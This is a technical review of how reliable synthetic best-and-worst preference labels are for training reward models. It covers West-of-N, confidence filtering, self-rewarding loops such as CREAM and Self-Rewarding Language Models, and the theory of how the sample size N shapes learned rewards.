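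A reward model's accuracy evidently depends on more than the share of correct labels, so label noise is probably not the only reason that ordinary self-training did badly. Under the Gaussian model, about 89% of the labels on best-against-random pairs would be correct at N = 64, compared with 72.5% for random pairs, yet best-against-random pairs produced the least accurate reward model of the four. Similarly, when Xiao and colleagues trained policies directly on preference pairs, using a less extreme rejected response gave a win rate about 3 points higher than the usual highest-against-lowest pair.

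The reward model trained on the best-and-worst labels was only as accurate as the pairwise labeller that produced them, which also weakens the case that the labels were nearly perfect. The 70.9% in the first row is the accuracy of a reward model that scores responses one at a time and was trained on the same human comparisons. The 1.6-point gain could therefore come from transferring the pairwise labeller's accuracy to a model that scores single responses.

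### Weaker labellers

Pace and colleagues repeated the procedure with six sets of starting data, some from people and others from language models. One method, RLCD, used opposite prompts, such as requests for a "coherent" and an "incoherent" summary, and labelled the response to the first prompt as preferred. Best-and-worst pairs improved the reward model in all six cases, but the gains were smaller where the labeller was less accurate, as with Anthropic's helpfulness data and the RLCD summaries.

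Wrong labels may not be the main reason for the small gains. The Gaussian model predicts that 97% of labels are correct at N = 64, even for the weakest of the three labellers trained on human comparisons. Noise in the test set would also make gains look smaller. If a fifth of the human choices in a test set were wrong at random, a reward model that improved by 2 points would appear to improve by only 1.2. A dataset with noisy human labels is likely to produce both a less accurate labeller and a less sensitive test.

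### What confidence filters achieve

Filtering the pairs improved the West-of-N results further. When Pace and colleagues kept only the pairs with high labeller confidence, the reward model's accuracy and its best-of-64 win rate both rose. When they instead dropped the pairs the policy was least likely to generate, accuracy rose less, but the reward model became better at picking good responses from the policy.

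Stiennon and colleagues, who released the Reddit dataset in 2020, had instead found that filtering human labels by confidence made the reward model worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that the filtering left too little data, which matters less when a developer can generate more pairs. They add that a human label on a close pair may still be informative, whereas the automated labeller is least reliable on those pairs.

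*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) tests a similar filter against known answers. A vote replaces the scoring model. The policy answers a mathematics problem eight times, the most common answer becomes the chosen response, and a less common one becomes the rejected response. The filter drops a problem if the most common answer gets too small a share of the votes.

For each cutoff, the paper reports how much more often the chosen response was correct than the rejected one. Pairs with two correct or two incorrect responses cancel out, so this difference equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The table includes the limits this difference puts on each share. The problems come from MATH, a set of competition questions.

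| Minimum vote share | Pairs left | Accuracy of chosen minus rejected | Pairs in the right order | Pairs in the wrong order | Policy's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 18–59% | at most 41% | 15.4% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 44–72% | at most 28% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 57–79% | at most 22% | 17.4% |
| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 68–84% | at most 16% | 14.8% |

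With eight votes, a 10% cutoff is less than one vote, so the first row is effectively unfiltered. Each stricter cutoff in the table improved the labels, but the policy, which started at 14.5%, did best with the 50% cutoff. The paper suggests that 700 pairs may have been too few to train it well.

Developers now apply such filters to best-and-worst pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe that samples four responses per prompt and has another language model, gpt-oss-120b, grade them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The recipe keeps a best-and-worst pair only if the grades differ by at least 2 and the better one is above 6. The second condition removes pairs whose best response was mediocre.

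How well such a cutoff works depends on whether the labeller's confidence is accurate. In the experiment with student profiles, the judge was overconfident. When it gave its favourite a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 (0.80 on average), the authors chose that favourite only 66% of the time.

### Checks against known answers

Labels can be checked without another judge when the problems have known answers. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* comes closest to testing best-and-worst labels directly. As a baseline for its voting method, it built best-and-worst pairs with ArmoRM, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters. The problems came from MATH, GSM8K (school mathematics) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), with 8 responses sampled for each mathematics problem and 16 for each puzzle.

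On all three datasets, ArmoRM ranked an incorrect response above a correct one more often than voting did. On ZebraLogic, voting put 12.3% more pairs in the right order. ArmoRM had been trained on problems from GSM8K and MATH, so only ZebraLogic tested it outside its training data. The paper shows the error rates in a chart, but it is unclear whether they cover only the highest- and lowest-scored responses, so we can't tell from them how often a best-and-worst label was wrong.

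Voting made fewer reversals partly because it produced more ties, which the method ignores in training. ArmoRM gave continuous scores, so it ranked responses that voting left tied.

The sizes of the training sets suggest that many of ArmoRM's pairs had no correct order, because both responses were correct or both were incorrect. On MATH, ArmoRM supplied 6,400 pairs, but a version that used the known answers found only 2,700 problems with a correct response to choose and an incorrect one to reject. On GSM8K, the figures were 5,500 and 4,400. If both versions started from the same problems and responses, at least 58% of ArmoRM's MATH pairs and 20% of its GSM8K pairs had no correct order.

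After one round of training on GSM8K, a policy that started at 41.2% accuracy reached 48.7% with ArmoRM's pairs, 61.0% with pairs chosen by vote and 61.4% with pairs based on the known answers. On MATH, the three methods gave 18.1%, 17.4% and 18.6%, respectively. The wide gap on GSM8K suggests that ArmoRM's labels were substantially worse there, even though it was trained on similar problems. The small differences on MATH are weak evidence about label accuracy, because the methods also supplied very different numbers of pairs.

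Small models that judge their own answers can be even less accurate. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters generated several answers and picked the best one. Their picks were 8 to 17 percentage points less accurate than a majority vote over the same answers.

### Checks by people

No known study has checked the labels on best-and-worst pairs against new human judgments. The closest studies test other kinds of synthetic pairs or compare model ratings with human ratings more generally.

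*PADMÉ* (2026) collected human votes on 150 synthetic pairs of agent runs, which are records of a language model working through a task. The labels matched the majority vote on 73.3% of the pairs. Two automatic filters then removed 46 pairs, and the labels matched the vote on 84.6% of the remaining 104. With so few pairs, the true rate for filtered pairs could plausibly be from about 78% to 92%.

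The first filter produced nearly all of the improvement. It rejected 36 pairs, and the label matched the human vote on only 14 of them. The second filter rejected 10 pairs, but the label matched on 8 of them, so it mostly discarded good data. A developer who tested only the complete pipeline would see the improvement but not how little the second filter contributed.

In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of preferences for written and spoken responses, human raters agreed more with each other when AI ratings distinguished between the two responses in a pair. This is some evidence for choosing pairs with a wide score gap, at least if the aim is a label that a random annotator would agree with. It doesn't show how often annotators would agree with the AI's ranking.

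*RE-PO* (2025), a paper on training with unreliable preference labels, gives an example of the kind of error an audit might find. A prompt asked for the number of a topic category and nothing else. The rejected response gave the right number and a short explanation. The chosen response gave the same number, then added a long series of unrelated problems and partly wrong solutions. The paper's method gave this label about a 4% probability of being correct.

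### Picking the best of several responses

Benchmarks for reward models give more recent figures, although most test a different skill from ordering the best and worst responses. The early ones used pairs, so random guessing would score 50%. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that the leading models had passed 95% on the first RewardBench, which made it hard to compare them. GPT-4 had also chosen the better response for some RewardBench prompts, which favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. On JudgeBench, a set of pairs with one correct and one incorrect response, the best reward model reached only 64.3%.

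In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) moved to groups of four responses, usually one correct and three incorrect, which lowers the chance level to 25%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas. The highest average score in the published results, which date from mid-2025, was 84.1%, by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Newer reward models may have beaten that score. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still used the benchmark in September 2026.

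*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) also used groups of four, but tested whether a reward model can recognise which style a user wants. Each of its 1,097 cases has four responses in different styles, and each prompt calls for one of them. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response 49.3% of the time.

| Test | Responses to choose from | Chance level | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First RewardBench | 2 | 50% | over 95% |
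| JudgeBench, reward models | 2 | 50% | 64.3% |
| RewardBench 2, average | 4 | 25% | 84.1% |
| RMGAP, pairs | 2 | 50% | 70.0% |
| RMGAP, groups | 4 | 25% | 49.3% |

Scores on RewardBench 2 vary widely by subject. The leading model scored 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. Malik and colleagues produced the off-topic answers by altering the prompts, whereas the mathematics and instruction responses were ordinary attempts by various models. The mathematics and instruction scores are therefore a better guide to how accurately a labeller would judge a policy's own samples.

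Picking the single correct response is harder than producing a correct best-and-worst label. Suppose the leading model labels the best and worst answers in each mathematics group. Its top pick is correct in 77.6% of groups, and the label is then correct because every other answer is wrong. In the other 22.4%, the label is reversed if the model ranks the correct answer last, and otherwise it compares two wrong answers. If the correct answer is equally likely to be ranked second, third or last, about 7% of all labels are reversed and 15% compare two wrong answers. In practice, the model probably ranks the correct answer second more often than last, so reversals should be rarer.

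A larger group makes it harder to pick the one correct response. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested language-model judges on records of research agents at work. The judges were less accurate when they had to find the one sound record among four to seven faulty ones than when they scored a single pair. Part of that decline comes from the lower chance of guessing correctly at random, which is 50% for a pair and 12.5% to 20% for those groups.

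When a sample can contain several correct answers, a larger N can make the labeller's top pick more likely to be correct. In *C2* (2026), a reward model chose among N answers by Qwen3-8B to each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The chosen answer was correct 43.9% of the time at N = 4 and 47.5% at N = 16. With a second reward model, accuracy rose from 41.4% to 44.4%. These gains are only six or seven questions each, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

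The most useful result for a developer choosing a labeller may come from Malik and colleagues, who tested 113 reward models. They generated 16 responses per prompt with one 8-billion-parameter policy, used each reward model to pick the best, and measured the quality of the picks on seven standard benchmarks. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of its picks. The correlation was weaker on some benchmarks, including one of instruction following and one of factual recall.

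Even this test covers only the top pick. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the policy's responses differ greatly from the benchmark's. A developer could check both the top and bottom picks directly by running the recipe on problems with known answers, using the same policy, labeller and N as in production, and counting correct, reversed and tied pairs separately.

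## What happens when a labeller is retrained on its own labels?

A check on one batch of labels applies only to the labeller and policy used for that batch, and a developer may soon replace both. If the reward model trained on best-and-worst pairs then labels the next batch, the process becomes a loop.

1. The current labeller picks best-and-worst pairs from the current policy's responses.
2. The developer trains a new reward model on those pairs, usually mixed with the original human ones.
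3. Reinforcement learning with the new reward model changes the policy.
4. The new reward model becomes the labeller, and the new policy supplies the next responses.

A simpler version keeps the policy fixed. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) relabels a fixed set of unlabelled pairs in every round and keeps only the labels on which the model is confident. The paper argues that without this filter, the final model would perform exactly like the initial one. If a student already reproduces its teacher's preferences perfectly, it has nothing new to learn from the teacher's labels. Any improvement has to come from selecting some labels over others, from new responses, or from outside evidence.

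### Why one round's guarantee does not cover the next

The West-of-N theorem takes the labeller's largest error, ε, as given. It limits how wrong the labels can be, but not how wrong the student will be after training on them.

A best-and-worst pair records which response won but not how confident the labeller was, so a student that fits such pairs perfectly will give every chosen response a probability close to 1. Suppose ε is 0.05, so the published floor is 90%, and only 90% of annotators would confirm some pair. The student is off by 0.1 on that pair, twice the teacher's limit. If that were its largest error, the floor for the labels it produces would be 80%. Repeating the argument gives 60% in the third round and 20% in the fourth. This calculation is pessimistic because real reward models don't fit every pair perfectly, but it isn't a worst case, because the student's errors on pairs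 it never saw could be larger.

The policy also changes. The earlier labeller badly overrates 1% of the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning rewards the policy for writing those responses, and if their share rises to 50%, the labeller's average error becomes 50 times larger, even though it would still give each response the same score. A test on the old policy's responses would not detect this increase.

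An error that teacher and student share is the hardest to detect. If the teacher always prefers the longer of two similar answers, its labels teach the student to do the same, and the two will agree on new pairs too. Only the human-labelled pairs in the training mix can contradict the error, and only if they compare responses where the error would change the label.

### The iterative West-of-N experiment

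Pace and colleagues ran the loop on the Reddit summaries. Each reward model was trained on pairs labelled by the previous one, again mixed with human comparisons, and the new responses came from a policy already updated with reinforcement learning. As the loop repeated, the gain in accuracy on held-out human comparisons shrank, but the quality of the responses the reward model picked as best-of-N kept rising. The paper shows these results only in a chart, and its text describes the gains as smaller but doesn't say that accuracy fell below the starting model's.

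Pace and colleagues interpret this as a better fit to the task. The current policy would rarely write the summaries in the held-out comparisons, so a reward model that specialises in the policy's own responses can lose some accuracy on those comparisons and still perform better at its task.

The same results could mean that the reward model was drifting away from human judgement. Model judges rated the best-of-N picks throughout the study, and they may have the same biases as the labeller. If both overrate a certain style of summary, the picks will appear to improve as retraining reinforces that style, even while agreement with people declines. Nothing published about the experiment rules out either explanation.

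New human comparisons of the latest policy's responses would help tell whether the reward model is adapting to the policy or drifting. On these pairs, later versions of the reward model should agree with people more often than earlier versions do if it is adapting, and less often if it is drifting. With about 1,000 comparisons per round, an audit would usually detect a drop from 80% agreement to 75%.

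The loop changed the responses and the labeller together, but a second experiment could isolate the effect of relabelling. A developer could train two reward models on the newest policy's responses, one with the original labeller's labels and one with the latest labeller's. If both do equally well, the benefit came from the new responses, and the extra rounds of self-labelling added risk without improving the reward model.

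### One model that writes and judges

Much of the later work on such loops builds on a design in which one model is both policy and labeller. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples. The model had generated the grading examples itself, but the researchers kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings.

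The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded each response out of 5 three times, and the three grades were averaged. The highest- and lowest-graded responses became a pair, unless their grades were equal. Yuan and colleagues trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. They ran two rounds, with 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second.

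| Model | Agreement with held-out human rankings | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Response length, relative to start | Accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-labelling | 78.7% | 9.9% | 1.0 | 60.3% |
| After one round | 80.4% | 15.4% | 1.4 | 59.3% |
| After two rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% | 2.3 | 57.7% |

The model became a slightly better judge even though the new pairs contained no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it became better at following instructions, including instructions to grade. Adding the human-checked grading examples had raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, while two rounds of self-labelling added 3 points. The test set had only 541 examples, so some of those 3 points could be chance.

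This agreement figure covers ranked human responses from an existing dataset, not the model's own best-and-worst pairs, so it doesn't show how many labels were correct in each round. In the other columns, GPT-4, which judged the win rate, preferred the model's answers more often after each round, but the answers also more than doubled in length, and accuracy on mathematics problems fell. Yuan and colleagues mention length as a possible factor in the win rate, but in a small blind evaluation on 50 prompts, they too preferred the later models' answers by a growing margin.

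They expected the improvement to level off in practice. One response has been to train the model's judging as well as its writing. Meta-Rewarding does this because, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that stops improving limits the quality of feedback and lets the policy exploit its errors. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies the loop to individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

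### Do successive labellers agree?

Smaller models have done worse. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly retrained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, with around 7 billion parameters, on their own labels. Models of this size judged poorly when asked to grade responses, so the labeller used an implicit reward, which is the log-probability of a response under the current model minus its log-probability under the initial one. A response scores highly if training has made it more likely. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) builds best-and-worst pairs from the same kind of score.

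To check the labels, Wang and colleagues had the current model and its predecessor rank the same five responses. They measured the share of the ten possible pairs that both models put in the same order, and how often both picked the same best and the same worst response.

| Llama 3 models compared | Pairs in the same order | Same best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| Two random rankings (calculated) | 50% | 5% |
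| Ordinary loop, first comparison | 39% | 3% |
| Ordinary loop, second comparison | 46% | 12% |
| With consistency check, first comparison | 73% | 19% |
| With consistency check, second comparison | 92% | 59% |

In the ordinary loop, successive labellers agreed less often than two random rankings would. This disagreement alone limits their average accuracy, because when two labellers order a pair differently, exactly one is right (assuming no ties). If they agree on 39% of pairs, their average accuracy can't exceed 39% + 61%/2, or about 70%.

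High agreement doesn't provide a similar guarantee, because the labellers may make the same mistakes. With 92% agreement, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 4% to 96%. Wang and colleagues also tested the models against known rankings. The consistency check did better than the alternatives, but no method got more than 70% of pairs right.

The check in *CREAM* softens the labels. If the average agreement is C, training aims for a probability of C that the chosen response is better, instead of 1. At C = 0.9 this is a mild correction for overconfidence, but below 0.5 it reverses the label. One of the paper's tables gives an average of 0.39 for the first round, so the method may have started by training the model slightly against its own preferences.

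Wang and colleagues extended the Llama 3 experiment to five rounds of self-labelling. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of questions with known answers, covering science, social situations and school mathematics.

| Rounds of self-labelling | Ordinary loop | With consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
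| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

With the ordinary loop, accuracy peaked after one round and then fell faster and faster. With the check, it peaked after three rounds and then fell only slightly. Llama 2 started much lower, at 49.4%. After two rounds, its accuracy was 40.1% with the ordinary loop and 50.5% with the check.

A decline like this isn't inevitable. *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general prompts, for two models trained with four rounds of self-rewarding. Between the first round and the fourth, the win rate rose from 20.1% to 24.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and from 19.5% to 26.1% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. These figures correct for response length.

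The two studies used different labellers, starting data and measures of success. Dong and colleagues report how often a judge prefers the model's answers, while Wang and colleagues report how often the answers are right. The two measures moved in opposite directions in Yuan and colleagues' experiment as well. A loop can therefore make answers more appealing to a judge without making them more accurate, so a rising win rate isn't evidence that the labels are still correct.

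### When the responses become too similar

As a policy improves, it may stop producing bad responses. The gap in quality between the best and worst of N then narrows, which makes the labels less reliable. In the Gaussian model with N = 4, halving the spread of true quality would cut the 72.5% labeller's share of correct labels from about 86% to about 73%.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) preserves the gap between chosen and rejected responses by taking them from different models. The rejected response comes from the initial model, and the chosen response comes from an additional "future" model trained in each round. The current model scores the future model's answers, and the method keeps a pair only if the chosen response has the higher score.

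Dong and colleagues also take every rejected response from the initial model. Their method, SynPO, trains a second model to rewrite the current policy's answers, using 18,000 GPT-4 Turbo answers as examples of good rewrites. The rewritten answer becomes the chosen response, and a small scoring model removes pairs without a clear gap in score. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Llama 3 model's win rate rose from 10.6% after one round to 32.1% after four. Pairs made from the best and worst of five fresh responses, with the same scoring model throughout, gave 7.2% after one round and 14.2% after four.

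The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wider gap, because SynPO also learned from GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a harder test, fell from 32.5% to 31.4% in the fourth round. Taking the rejected response from an old model also assumes that newer answers are better. If the policy has started to drift, the labels will favour the drifted answers, and the only safeguard is a scoring model that may have drifted in the same way.

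### When self-training corrects errors and when it amplifies them

A labeller repeatedly retrained on its own labels can converge to wrong labels. Wang and colleagues prove that this loop converges under idealised conditions. Labelling each pair the way the current model already prefers can't increase the training loss, and neither can fitting the model to those labels. Since the loss can't fall below zero, it must settle. This argument doesn't depend on the true reward, and a model that is consistently wrong can have a very low loss.

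A stronger result comes from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They study a model whose reward for a response is simply the response's log-probability under the model itself. Their measure of a bad starting point is κ, the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's favourite response. If the favourite typically has a probability of 1%, κ is about 100. On the hardest problems, the chance that a single round fails is at least of the order of

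√( κ × ln(number of candidate models) / n ),

where n is the number of training pairs, so a model with very diffuse preferences needs a lot of data. Over repeated rounds, the influence of κ shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√n.

"Failure" here means that the trained model gives its most likely response a probability of 50% or less, so a model that gives a false answer 95% of the time counts as a success. The result explains how a loop can become stable and confident from a poor start, but not how it can become accurate.

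Their update rule also shows which errors disappear. With ideal training at one natural setting, each round squares the probability of every response and rescales the total to 1. Suppose a problem has one right and one wrong answer, and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. Over three rounds, that rises to 69%, 84% and then 96%. If it starts at 40%, it falls to 31%, 16% and then 4%.

Self-training of this kind therefore corrects mistakes that the model makes less than half the time and reinforces those it makes more often. Suppose the model initially gives the right answer 60% of the time on each of 70 problems and 40% of the time on each of another 30. Overall accuracy rises from 54% to about 68% after three rounds, but it can never pass 70%, and the model ends up almost certain of a wrong answer on the other 30 problems. A majority vote over many samples from the original model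 would already have achieved 70%.

A separate reward model follows a similar pattern. The loop can correct the teacher's random mistakes, but it passes on systematic ones, such as a preference for length.

### What outside evidence changes

Fresh human labels can contradict a shared error if they cover the kinds of response the policy now writes. Pace and colleagues modelled their loop on the development of Llama 2, in which Meta repeatedly collected new human comparisons of the latest policy's responses. They replaced those comparisons with synthetic ones and kept reusing the original human data. That data still limits drift on the kinds of response it contains, but it can't correct habits the policy has acquired since.

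A developer can also make better use of a fixed set of human labels. *PerSPL* (2026), a method for learning individual users' preferences, fits its confidence estimates only to labelled comparisons, so the model's confidence isn't checked against its own labels. To keep old labels from accumulating, it replaces all the synthetic labels after each round and restarts the reward model from random values. Errors can still pass from one round to the next because each set of synthetic labels comes from a model trained partly on the previous set.

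Verifiable answers provide outside evidence without new annotators. Wang and colleagues replaced self-labelling with an external reward model, InternLM2, and used the known answers to the training questions to improve its scores. Llama 2's average accuracy rose from 49.4% to 59.4% in two rounds, while with self-labelling it fell to 40.1%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the answers and how much from the better scorer.

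With Llama 3, this outside help raised average accuracy from 80.2% to 83.1% in the first round, but the average fell to 82.1% in the second, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 80.8% to 76.0%. So bad labels are probably not the only reason that repeated rounds can make a model worse.

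## Does a correct label make a useful training pair?

A reward model trained only on correct labels can still rank responses badly. If every training pair contains an excellent answer and gibberish, the labels will all be correct, but they will provide little information about which of two decent answers is better.

Pukdee and colleagues assume a perfect labeller and no ties, so any weakness in the trained reward model must come from something other than wrong labels, such as which pairs were used or how many there were.

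### How often each response is picked

For a given response, let F be the probability that a random response from the policy is no better than it, and let F⁻ be the probability that a random response is strictly worse. The response is the best-of-N if none of the N samples is better and at least one of them is the response itself. The condition for worst-of-N is the same, with "worse" in place of "better".

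P(best-of-N) = F^N − (F⁻)^N

P(worst-of-N) = (1 − F⁻)^N − (1 − F)^N

Suppose a policy can write only four equally likely responses, ranked A, B, C and D from best to worst. For B, F is 0.75 and F⁻ is 0.5.

| Response | Best-of-2 | Worst-of-2 | Best-of-8 | Worst-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44% | 6% | 90% | 0.002% |
| B | 31% | 19% | 10% | 0.4% |
| C | 19% | 31% | 0.4% | 10% |
| D | 6% | 44% | 0.002% | 90% |

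### The reward learned from independent draws

The mathematics is simplest if the chosen and rejected responses come from separate samples. The developer draws N responses and keeps the best, then draws N new ones and keeps the worst. This isn't how developers build best-and-worst pairs, but it gives a reference case with an exact answer. With unlimited data, the reward model learns

r = ln( P(best-of-N) / P(worst-of-N) ),

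plus a constant that can differ between prompts. In earlier work on pairwise comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues proved that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly whenever the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws, and that the reward is the logarithm of this kind of ratio.

For the four responses, the learned rewards at N = 2 are 1.95, 0.51, −0.51 and −1.95. At N = 8 they are 10.98, 3.21, −3.21 and −10.98. The order is right both times, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that it always is.

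The sizes are another matter. The formula uses only the rank of each response and how often the policy writes it, so the learned rewards would be the same whether A was far better than B or barely better. If a policy has a huge number of possible responses, each very unlikely, the formula simplifies to roughly

r ≈ (N − 1) × ln( F / (1 − F) ).

A response that beats 90% of the policy's output gets a reward of about 2.2 × (N − 1), and one that beats 99% gets about 4.6 × (N − 1). The reward measures how a response ranks among the policy's own responses, so the same response would get a lower reward with a stronger policy.

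Drawing the two responses independently also produces wrong labels, even with a perfect labeller, because the best of one sample can be worse than the worst of another. At N = 2, both draws give the same response 17% of the time, and the developer discards those pairs. Of the remaining pairs, 12% have the worse response labelled as preferred. These reversals give the learned margins a definite size. In pairs of B and C, the label favours B 74% of the time, which corresponds to a reward margin of 1.02.

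### Pairs from one sample

In a real best-and-worst pair, both responses come from the same N samples, so the chosen one is never worse than the rejected one. Whenever B is paired with C, the label favours B. The Bradley-Terry formula never reaches a probability of 1, so no finite reward margin fits these labels perfectly. The penalty is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. If nothing limits the rewards, the reward model can always lower the penalty by widening the margin.

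Such pairs give only the order of the responses, so the margins in the trained reward model depend on when training stops, how the developer penalizes large rewards, and what functions the model can represent. A developer who wants to use those margins as confidence values should first check them against other data.

Pukdee and colleagues show that the best-fitting reward models for the two kinds of data converge as N grows, provided that rewards are bounded and any blend of two permitted reward models is also permitted. They measure the gap between the models as the average squared difference between their margins. For best-and-worst pairs, this gap is at most a constant times ρ^N, where ρ is below 1. If the rejected response is a random one from the same sample, the upper bound shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/(N − 1).

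The faster result is weaker than it sounds because ρ can be very close to 1. In the proof, ρ is 1 minus the smaller of the probabilities of the policy's best and worst possible responses. In the four-response example, ρ is 0.75 and ρ^8 is about 0.10. But if the best possible response turns up once in a million samples, ρ^64 is still above 0.9999, so the bound has barely decreased by N = 64.

The average also covers only the pairs in the training data. The proof works by showing that both kinds of data end up almost always comparing the best response with the worst. Two reward models can agree closely on that comparison and still disagree about the responses in between.

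### Margin against connectivity

The one clear benefit of a larger N in the reference case is that the learned margins grow roughly in proportion to N. The margin between B and C rises from 1.02 at N = 2 to 6.42 at N = 8. A reward model trained on limited data will get its rewards slightly wrong, and a wide margin makes such errors less likely to reverse the order.

The drawback is that the training pairs cover fewer comparisons. The table shows how often two comparisons appear when the developer draws the best and worst responses independently, before discarding duplicates.

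| N | A chosen over D | B compared with C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 13% |
| 4 | 47% | 7% |
| 8 | 81% | 0.9% |
| 16 | 98% | 0.01% |

Pairs from one sample follow the same pattern. At N = 2, each of the six possible comparisons makes up 17% of the data. At N = 8, A against D makes up 80%, and B against C only 0.4%.

Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the comparisons that matter at test time. It is based on the average squared difference between two reward models' margins. Connectivity is the smallest possible ratio of this average on the training pairs to the same average on the test pairs, over any two reward models that the developer might train. If it is low, two reward models can nearly agree on the training pairs and still disagree at test time.

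For example, suppose two reward models differ only in the reward they give B. If the test compares random pairs, half of them include B. In the independent best-and-worst data, about 10% of pairs include B at N = 8, and 1% at N = 16. Connectivity is therefore at most 0.2 at N = 8 and 0.02 at N = 16.

Pukdee and colleagues prove upper bounds on connectivity, but the bounds contain a term that doesn't shrink as N grows, so they don't show on their own that connectivity keeps falling. This example does show it for best-and-worst pairs, but only if the reward model can change its reward for B without changing its rewards for the other responses. A real reward model usually can't, because it scores responses through shared features. If A beats D because A is more accurate, a model that learns to recognise accuracy may rank B and C correctly without training on a comparison between them.

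### What happened when N varied

Pukdee and colleagues first tested the trade-off on synthetic data. They created 16 items, each a list of 128 random numbers, and used every item as both a prompt and a possible response. A small neural network supplied the true rewards, and they trained another network of the same design on up to 131,072 pairs. In each pair, the chosen response was the best of N, and the rejected one was an independent random draw.

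With few pairs, a larger N gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 did at least as well as any larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. The same perfect labeller produced all the labels at N = 8, so unreliable scoring can't explain the difference. The pattern was the same when the rejected item was the worst of N, also drawn independently.

They attribute the result to lower connectivity, but that can only be part of the explanation in the experiment with random rejected items. Every item was equally likely to be rejected, so all 16 kept appearing in the data. When the test distribution is also uniform, connectivity as they define it can't fall below 0.5 for any N. Their accuracy bound has an error term proportional to 1/(N² × connectivity). Going from N = 2 to N = 8 increases N² enough to divide that term by 16, while lower connectivity can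 at most double it, so these two factors alone would favour N = 8.

The rest is probably because the outcomes become too predictable. If the best response wins almost every comparison it appears in, its wins over C and D don't show which of those two is better. In the four-response example with a random rejected response, direct comparisons of C and D fall from 8% of the data at N = 2 to about 0.1% at N = 8. The accuracy bound includes this effect in a factor that is treated as constant, but that factor grows exponentially with the largest reward the model can give, and the target rewards grow with N.

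The second experiment used real text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered prompts from UltraFeedback, and a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, supplied the true rewards for both training and testing. The new reward model was a fixed copy of Llama with one trainable layer added.

Larger N again helped when pairs were scarce. For instance, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2, but required twice as many responses (32,768 rather than 16,384). Best-and-worst pairs did better than best-and-random pairs when there were few of them, and about the same when there were many.

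This time, N = 2 caught up with the larger values of N but never overtook them. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity mattered less because the test pairs weren't spread evenly over all possible comparisons. The reward model's design may also have reduced its importance, since a single layer on top of fixed features can't adjust one response's reward independently of the rest. The synthetic data also had only 1,920 possible comparisons, so the largest training set repeated each one about 68 times on average. Preference datasets for language models rarely have nearly that much repetition.

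Their advice is to use a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are cheap, but this depends on how the developer counts labels. They say finding the best of N takes at most log₂N comparisons, which is 4 for N = 16. But 4 is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes 15 comparisons. Finding both the best and the worst takes 22, so 2,048 best-and-worst pairs at N = 16 require 45,056 comparisons, against 8,192 for the larger dataset at N = 2. A large N therefore saves human effort only if people can pick out the best and worst by looking at the whole sample, which may be realistic for images but less so for long answers.

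### Changing what the policy produces

A developer can also widen particular margins by changing the policy's mix of responses. In the reference case, the margin between two responses widens as more of the policy's output falls between them in quality. Pukdee and colleagues call this share the between mass. To separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, for example, they recommend sampling many answers that are flawed but not dangerous.

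One experiment used 512 best-and-random pairs at N = 4 and varied how many responses were sampled from chosen bands of the score distribution. On a safety dataset, sampling more low-scoring responses raised accuracy, and sampling more high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. On general prompts, concentrating the sample in the middle and upper part of the score range lowered accuracy.

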